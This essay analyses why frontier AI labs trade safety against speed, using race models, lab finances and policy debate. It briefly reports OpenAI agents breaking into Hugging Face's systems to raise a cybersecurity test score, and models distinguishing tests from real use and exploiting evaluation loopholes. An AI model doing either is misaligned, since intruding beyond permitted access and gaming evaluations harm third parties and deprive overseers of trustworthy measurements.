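# Safety versus Speed in Frontier AI Labs: Competition, Rapid Growth and the Difficulty of Measuring Prevented Disasters

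## Frontier labs, their release cycle and where safety work takes time

A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability yet reached. For every model, it decides how much time, computing power and staff to spend on preventing harm instead of on bringing out the next model sooner. In September, Axios described the dilemma as a choice between slowing down, at the risk of falling behind, and pressing ahead, at the risk of losing control (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

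### The developers and the distance between them

Three American companies lead in December 2026: Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta and xAI, which Elon Musk founded, also train large models. Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek are among the strongest Chinese labs. They release many of their models with open weights, which means anyone can download and run them.

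The leading labs' best models are close in capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on it in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which put Google closer to the front than it had been since February. Anthropic and OpenAI are also close in size. In the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Parekh (2026) put their annualised revenue at about $81 billion and $70 billion respectively.

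Mantell and Stewart wrote for Epoch that the best open-weight models scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. So if a leading lab stopped improving its models for six months, its customers might be able to download one about as good, at least in cybersecurity. If a safety delay lasts longer than about six months, the lab has to accept losing its lead.

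A lab's velocity is how fast it moves from an idea or a training run to a more capable model in use, and it has no agreed unit. ABC News reported one outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dates a drastic acceleration across the industry to roughly the summer of 2026. He attributes it mainly to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models. He proposes pacing, which means limiting the speed of capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

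### One model, from training run to release

Safety work is the testing, alignment research, monitoring, security and documentation meant to prevent harm from a model. The safety tax is the extra time, computing power or money this work takes, along with any loss in the model's performance. Labs do safety work at several stages of development, and it delays something different at each one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research, sets out these stages and notes that they overlap in practice.

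Staff first collect and clean a huge number of examples, mostly from the internet, filtering out duplicates and harmful material. They can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The filtering takes labour, and training cannot begin until it is done.

Pretraining comes next, when the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Bengio and colleagues say this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The main safety decision is whether to start. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to Parekh. A lab can also stop training after it has begun. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise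 their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The pretrained model then goes through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not. The reward may come from human judgements, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and code. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. A requirement that the model refuse to help with weapons, or that it not deceive users, can therefore add another round of training and testing, which delays every later stage. At about this point, engineers also build the model into a product, adding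 web access, other tools and often a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Adding the filter delays the launch only once, but running it uses computing power for as long as the product operates.

Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model within the company, often before a public release and sometimes without one. Bengio and colleagues single it out as a part of development that outsiders know very little about. Safety work at this stage consists of assessing risks before staff can use the model, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does. Because models now help build their successors, delays here slow research as well as sales. Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

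The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much it slows AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to compare Anthropic's two measures. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would set it back by only two or three days, because the lab's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks the second estimate is slightly too low, and both depend on a speculative model, but the reasoning behind the difference is sound. A pause does little to slow progress if the people and chips it frees go straight to other capability work.

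Internal deployment may also be the last stage for some models. According to Axios reporting from November 2026, summarised by Parekh, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most capable internal models can be released safely. They disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

Safety work conflicts most visibly with the release schedule during pre-deployment testing, when a lab checks a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, because the lab has a nearly finished product it could be selling. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards and make sure it met a cybersecurity threshold, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Inconclusive tests can also add work before a release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards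 before releasing new models because they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

The tests themselves are becoming less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving but getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A lab should expect to spend more to get as much assurance about this year's model as it had about last year's. Amodei also wants outsiders involved before testing starts, as embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab who can examine the training process as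 well as the finished model.

Releasing a model also involves paperwork. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a company's written policy, applied across models, on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. A safety case is more demanding than either, because the developer has to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A California law, SB 53, now requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, as Amodei explained in a statement supporting it. Anthropic has proposed going further, with a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder. After release,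 the lab still has to monitor how people use the model and fix problems, while much of the company has moved on to the next model.

### Time, chips and people

Safety work draws on three resources, and "slowing down" is an accurate description of only one of them.

Of the resources that safety work takes, calendar time is the one rivals can see. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, American developers might spend six months of that lead on safety. This approach requires a lead, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which are tied at the top of Epoch's index, have none over each other.

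Safety work also uses computing power, though this is less visible. A large evaluation, a monitoring system that reads everything an agent does and an experiment on why models deceive all need chips that could be used to train or serve a model. This work need not delay anything if a lab has chips to spare, but labs seldom feel that they do. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, posted on calv.info in 2025, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at the company, wrote that almost every other expense there was a rounding error compared with the cost of graphics processors, the chips that run models.

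Staff attention may be the hardest of the three to secure. The people who can judge whether a strange test result is a fluke or a warning are often the same people needed for the next training run. French-Owen described how quickly staff can move between projects at OpenAI. When the team building Codex, a coding agent, needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, two arrived from ChatGPT the next day. French-Owen also observed that researchers tend to choose their own problems, and that nobody will probably work on one they consider boring or already solved. This is a problem for safety work, much of which is repetitive checking.

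A lab can trade one of these resources for another, within limits. With more chips, it can run tests in parallel and finish sooner. A waiting period takes days but hardly any chips or staff. A system card needs someone who understands the results, and extra hardware does little to speed up that person's work.

Some safety work has no net downside for a lab because it also improves the product. Data cleaning that removes harmful material also removes duplicates and improves the dataset, and training on human preferences makes a model more useful as well as less likely to cause harm. Responsible practices can also help a lab recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Amodei writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice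 afterwards. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which rivals match each other's safety improvements.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a lab which leads in order to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to build powerful models faster. That is a bad bargain if the "top" they are racing towards is still not safe enough. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. These sacrifices imply that safety does not always pay for itself.

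### Where the "safety-velocity" framing came from

The phrase "Safety-Velocity Paradox" comes from a July 2025 article in the trade outlet AI News, which TAO Daily reposted as *Can speed and safety truly coexist in the AI race?* The article combined statements by two people who had worked at OpenAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, had called xAI's launch of a Grok model "completely irresponsible" because it came without a public system card or detailed safety evaluations. French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI, had reported that many people there worked on safety but that the company did not publish most of their work. Together, their statements made it hard to describe OpenAI as careful and xAI as careless.

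AI News suggested that in such a fast environment, publishing safety research feels like a distraction from the race. In his essay, French-Owen gives no reason why the safety work stays unpublished, and he attributes OpenAI's secrecy to the scrutiny the company is under. The journalist's inference that speed discourages publication is plausible, but a single memoir is not enough to establish it.

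The article's more lasting contribution was to name three forces behind the conflict. Competition was the obvious one. Part of the risk created by one lab's speed falls on other people, so the lab does not count it, which economists would call an externality. Another was culture. AI News applied French-Owen's description of early OpenAI as a group of "scientists and tinkerers" to the labs in general, which it saw as prizing breakthroughs over methodical process.

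The last was measurement. A company can easily measure speed and performance, but it has great difficulty measuring the disasters its precautions prevented, because it would have to know what would have happened without them. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, gives partial evidence. Amodei reads the Hugging Face breach in roughly this way. It hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but in his view a more capable swarm of similarly misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe.

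Three questions follow. How far does competition push labs below the level of safety work they would all prefer, and what would let them slow down together? What happens to careful practice inside a company that triples its staff in a year? How can a board, an investor or a voter give a lab proper credit for preventing a disaster?

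## Why developers in a race choose less safety than they would all prefer

Take two labs that are level with each other, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in October 2026, and suppose that whichever finishes its next model first wins a market worth 100. Each can do its safety work in full or skip it. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips the work, that lab always finishes first. But a winner that skipped the work has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the market for everyone. These numbers are only an illustration, and they give the following expected payoffs:

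| | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab does the safety work** | 50 for each | 0 for the lab, 70 for the rival |
| **Lab skips it** | 70 for the lab, 0 for the rival | 35 for each |

Skipping safety work raises a lab's payoff from 50 to 70 if its rival does the work, and from 0 to 35 if its rival skips it too. Each lab therefore does better by skipping the work whatever the other does, so both skip it and get 35, when both could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither lab is reckless or misinformed.

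The result depends on the payoffs. In the table, a disaster is no worse for a lab than losing the race. If a disaster lowered each lab's payoff by a further 100, skipping safety work against a careful rival would yield 40 (70 minus 30% of 100), less than the 50 from staying careful. Against a rival that skips, skipping would still be better, yielding 5 instead of −30. The game would then have two stable outcomes, one where both labs are careful and one where both skip, and each lab would want to match the other. This is a stag hunt, in which a lab's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

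*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race to build superintelligence is a stag hunt for anyone who takes disaster seriously. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a disaster probability of 10%. The essay is mainly about whether countries should build such a system at all, but the distinction also matters for labs. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma cuts safety even if it is certain that its rival will not, while a lab in a stag hunt cuts safety only because it doubts that its rival will maintain it.

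### How much safety a lead can buy

Real labs choose how much safety work to do, and one of them usually has a lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both facts in a simple model, and a lot of later work builds on it.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because those teams never finish.

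A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Because the score subtracts safety from capability, a capability lead of one unit exactly offsets complete safety. If complete safety would take ten months of work, a lead of 0.3 units is equivalent to three months.

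Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the gap between the top two teams Δ, and let the leader choose safety s. The second team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and that success is worth 1 − e to the second team, so this option is worth (1 − e)s.
- It can cut its own safety until it overtakes. It starts Δ behind, so its safety has to fall just below s − Δ. A winner's expected payoff equals its safety level, so this option is worth almost s − Δ.

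Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of at most Δ/e without making it worthwhile to overtake. Once the gap is as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety, so the value stops at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for the case of full information, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) states the same rule. Δ/e is only an upper limit, because the leader would lose at that level if the second team had already cut its safety further than it had to.

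With a gap of 0.3, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6 and cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%. At e = 0.5, letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the second team. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, so it gains nothing by trying.

If both teams could commit to complete safety, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1, and the second team's from 0.3 to 0.5. They don't choose complete safety because a leader that did so alone would lose the race to a team with safety of just under 0.7.

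Taken literally, the formula also implies that two level labs do no safety work, which is false, since Anthropic delayed pretraining while it was level with OpenAI. The formula leaves out other reasons for a lab to do safety work: laws, customers who want reliable products, employees who would resign, and the loser's chance to compete in the next round. It is more useful for predicting the direction of change, with a larger lead making it easier for a lab to do safety work and a greater fear of losing making it harder.

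### More rivals and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
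|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. When every team knows every team's capability, the risk rises because the average gap between the top two teams shrinks from a third to a sixth. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the risk rises because a team's low safety harms it only if it wins, and with five teams it wins only a fifth of the time. The exception is that extra teams can lower the risk if μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team seldom wins a large race.

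The effect of information is more surprising, because the race is safest in every case when teams know nothing about their rivals. A team in that position has to assume that a small cut in safety will probably not change who wins, but if it knows it is just behind, it can work out exactly how small a cut would put it in front.

Transparency about capabilities can also make a race safer, so this result is not an argument against transparency in general. In the table, when e = 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. A later paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), describes a model in which publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a very bitter race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Frontier labs could hardly avoid learning about each other's capabilities anyway, since anyone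 can run benchmarks on a released model.

### Who bears the risk of speed

Suppose the Armstrong model has three teams, e is 0.5, and the winner lowers its safety by 0.1. The winner's expected payoff falls by 0.1. Each of the other two teams' expected payoffs falls by 0.05, because they would have gained something from a rival's safe win. Half of the industry's loss therefore falls on teams that had no say in the decision. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this kind of externality the hazard externality.

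The externality is larger when the public is counted, because most of the people a serious accident would harm own no part of any lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) treats this as an ordinary market failure and notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, come late or are hard to trace. Even a lab with no competitors would have this problem. Competition adds another, because a lab that slows down can also lose the race.

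*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry then reaches AGI sooner, with a higher risk of disaster when it does.

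Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to gain from the arrival of AGI if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, it expects to lose but races anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

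This would explain how a chief executive can warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and keep building without contradiction. A common rule would relieve the competitive pressure on every firm, including the one asking for it. Asking for the rule does not prove that an executive is sincere, because a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for the same one. The model is also too abstract to show whether three leading American labs are above or below the critical size.

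Giving each firm more money and chips always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk in a market below the critical size, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it raises the risk in a market above that size.

Jensen and colleagues found a similar reversal in a model of chip prices. In the model, labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and safety may get harder to achieve as performance rises. Cheaper chips make a disaster more likely when that effect is strong and less likely when it is weak. If safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, the turning point is where a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by 1%. METR's finding that the most important abilities are getting harder to measure suggests that the effect is strengthening, though it does not show which side of the turning point labs are on.

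Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one lab can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small. A lab that nobody can catch has resources to spare, which is also why a large gap is safe in the Armstrong model. A small subsidy, however, can increase the risk.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, that the threat of a disaster, however bad, would not frighten everyone into waiting.

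Tan imagines two players, either of which can deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy is the leader, and deploying costs it I. With probability π the AI is safe. It is then worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a disaster, which costs each player D. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. As long as the follower's share is below half, leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however terrible the disaster would be.

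For example, suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), with π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 1,000. A player prefers leading to following once V exceeds 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only once V exceeds 262.5. Between those values, both players rush to deploy even though they expect a loss, because they expect a larger loss from following. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 512.5, so a worse disaster widens the region.

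The algebra is correct, but it only compares leading now with following now. In both cases somebody deploys at once, with the same chance of disaster. Leaving out the case in which nobody deploys yet is a serious omission, because in Tan's own model π rises with the time spent on safety research.

With the same numbers and V at 100, leading now is worth −130 and following now is worth −200. If a few more months of research would raise π from 0.8 to 0.9, and both players wait and then have an even chance of leading, each expects −60. Waiting together is 70 better than leading now, though never deploying, at zero, would be better still. The advantage of waiting again depends on D, the size of the disaster. It grows to 170 when D is 2,000, and there is none when D is below 300.

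The cancellation therefore holds for a player who is sure that the rival will deploy immediately whatever happens, but it fails if waiting lowers the risk and the rival would wait too. Likewise, in the opening table, extra harm from a disaster does not affect the lab's choice when the rival skips its safety work, but it can decide that choice when the rival is careful.

Tan openly treats the rival's acceleration as the default, and contrasts this with earlier work in which players decide whether to race at all and cooperation is stable if a disaster would be bad enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) likewise finds that a high enough shared hazard rules out racing in a model where firms can pause while safety catches up. Frontier labs seem closer to these cases than to Tan's. They spend months on a model and have delayed some, so a lab that waits a few weeks is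 not certain to see a rival immediately release a catastrophic system. Its leaders may still believe that a rival would, and then they will behave as Tan predicts.

In Tan's other, more troubling result, a lab that thinks it is safer than its rival has more reason to hurry the worse a disaster would be. Suppose a lab thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. By its estimate, leading makes a disaster less likely, which adds D × (0.8 − 0.7) to the case for going first, or 100 if D is 1,000. Tan reads public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk in this way, though they cannot all be right that their own lab is the safest.

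### Copying a rival's shortcuts

The models so far assume that every lab works out its best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates developers who copy whoever is doing well. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then repeat their rival's last move. Unsafe development is faster by a factor s, but the developer may lose everything, with a probability that reaches p if it is unsafe throughout.

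When the prize is large and close, a pair of unsafe developers shares it s times sooner than a safe pair, but loses it with probability p. The unsafe pair therefore does worse than the safe pair when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% if unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. But when developers copy the winner, copying favours safe development only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%, because an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes the whole prize. Between 33% and 78%, the population shifts to unsafe development, although everyone would do better if all were safe.

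Below 33%, developers as a group do best if they all develop unsafely. That calculation counts only their own gains and losses, so it doesn't show what the public should accept. When the prize is far off and developers live on what they earn along the way, safe behaviour spreads more easily, and Han and colleagues worry instead about too much caution. A shared belief that the prize is near can therefore do harm, whether or not it is true.

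Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that who competes with whom made little difference when every developer had the same number of rivals. But unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. This offers little reassurance about the frontier, where a handful of labs all compete with one another.

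Fernández Domingos and Han then tested the race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Their main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. Each person played as a company racing one competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

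The risk fell only on the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The rules create a sharp version of the dilemma. In a nine-round race, the average length the rules imply, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe each earn 59 points, while two who always choose Unsafe can each expect about 7. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 99, because that player wins the whole prize at a risk of only 10%.

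Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. The first was that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that a person's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at either level of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The arithmetic above may explain part of this, since one Unsafe move is tempting at any of these risks.

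The clearest of the other patterns the researchers looked for was that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival did. In one regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. People who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was statistically significant (p = 0.048) only in an analysis that also controlled for each player's first move, and it applied only when both players had just chosen Safe. In the regression the researchers had planned in advance, even the effect of the rival's move narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Both findings are unsettled and worth testing again.

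A paid game like this can show how people respond to incentives when the researcher controls everything else. In this game, anonymous strangers with no ideology or history of conflict often chose a risky shortcut, and they seem to have reacted more to each other than to the size of the risk. This supports the evolutionary models' assumption that developers respond to a rival's shortcuts by taking their own.

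The experiment cannot show how strongly a company would react. The prize was £2, and one person made each decision in under two minutes, whereas a lab has lawyers, a board and engineers who can object. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, which removes the hazard externality. Participants also saw their competitor's choice after every round, whereas a lab may not learn for months, if ever, that a rival shortened its testing. If the pattern holds for companies, it should be strongest for shortcuts that rivals can see, such as an early release date or a missing system card.

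## How money, customers and rivals shape release dates and testing time

A lab spends heavily on its next model long before it knows whether that model will be safe to release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for future models in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion on serving its existing models to customers. Customers don't pay for a model until they can use it, so every extra week of testing delays the return on that spending.

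### What the labs have promised to pay

Anthropic's financial figures became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed a Form S-1, the prospectus an American company submits before first selling shares to the public. According to Kahn, Anthropic has committed to spending at least $475 billion on future cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including its chip leases. It must pay much of that no matter how little computing its customers use.

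Most of Anthropic's customers have not committed to long-term spending. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80% of its first-half revenue of $16.28 billion, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to deliver, roughly 2% of its $475 billion in cloud commitments. The company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic told investors. Spread evenly over five years, its cloud commitments would come to $95 billion a year, more than its annualised revenue in the autumn.

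OpenAI is in a similar position. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In February 2026 it told investors to expect a computing bill of about $600 billion, and by July its estimate was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It expected to use up $278 billion in cash in the process, less than it had projected earlier.

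A short delay need not bankrupt a leading lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so it can afford to release a model six weeks late. A year without growth would be much harder to absorb, so the commitments probably discourage a long pause more than they discourage another two weeks of tests.

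Stock market listings add to the pressure. Anthropic has applied to join the Nasdaq exchange. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Parekh expects its shares to start trading in 2027. Mills writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that both companies hope for valuations in the trillions and have to keep improving their models to justify them. The money spent on expanding AI also has to be earned back, and Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that this spending will exceed $7 trillion worldwide over five years.

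Anthropic's new shareholders could not force faster releases through their votes alone. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money for chips.

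A prospectus is also a poor guide to how a lab will trade safety against speed. Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but such a warning doesn't commit the company to anything. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other labs did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Yet a few weeks later, the company unilaterally delayed its next pretraining run. Mowshowitz also says recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, because Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. Recursive self-improvement is also the activity Anthropic's chief executive most wants to slow, so if Mowshowitz is right, the company has told investors that its income depends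 on something its chief executive wants to restrain.

### Customers who can leave

A release date matters commercially only if customers notice which lab has the better model, and there is some evidence that they do. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was 45% higher than in the second quarter. Those figures and the first-half total imply growth of roughly 150% from the first quarter to the second.

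Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Astra can explain only part of the slowdown, since OpenAI released it on 3 September, with four weeks of the quarter left. Mowshowitz also mentions that customers had concerns about data retention and that businesses may use less AI in summer. Growth of 150% a quarter could not have lasted in any case. The episode is consistent with customers punishing a lab that falls behind, but it cannot show how much a delay of a few weeks would cost.

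*Anthropic* (2026), a research note published earlier in the year by the financial data company PitchBook, suggests the opposite. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while switching costs last longer. Engineers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software, and replacing the underlying model doesn't undo that work. A lab with customers like these could let a rival lead for a few months without losing them. Third-quarter revenue also fits this account, since it grew more slowly but did not fall. However, customers who pay by usage can send new work to a competitor without cancelling anything.

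Open-weight models attract customers with low prices. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Many customers do not need the newest abilities, so a model months behind the frontier can be good enough.

A lab can respond to a cheaper rival by releasing a better model or lowering its prices, and Anthropic did both on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the new models at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, less than their predecessors (a token is a short piece of text). Lower prices give a lab more time before its next release without shortening any test. They also reduce revenue per unit of computing power, and Anthropic's prospectus lists forced price cuts as a risk.

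### The argument that China will not wait

Some officials treat speed as a matter of national security. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". President Trump repeated that month that he would not slow AI down, Mills reports.

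The argument holds only if China would keep going, an American delay would let it take the lead, and losing the lead would be worse than the accidents a delay might prevent. Bessent's remark is the most extreme form of the third claim. In the Armstrong model, when rivals fear losing this much, the leader can take only the precautions that won't lose it the lead, but a country that is ahead can still take some.

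Epoch puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months, which is a rough guide to how long a delay would let China take the lead. The figure covers only cybersecurity and released models, and a Chinese lab could have a stronger model in private. If the true gap is anywhere near that size, the United States would not lose its lead by testing for two more weeks. Repeated delays would add up, though, and it might well lose its lead if it paused for a year.

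Amodei accepts much of the China argument but still wants a slower pace. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. On this view, competition with China limits how long a delay can last, which is a weaker claim than Bessent's.

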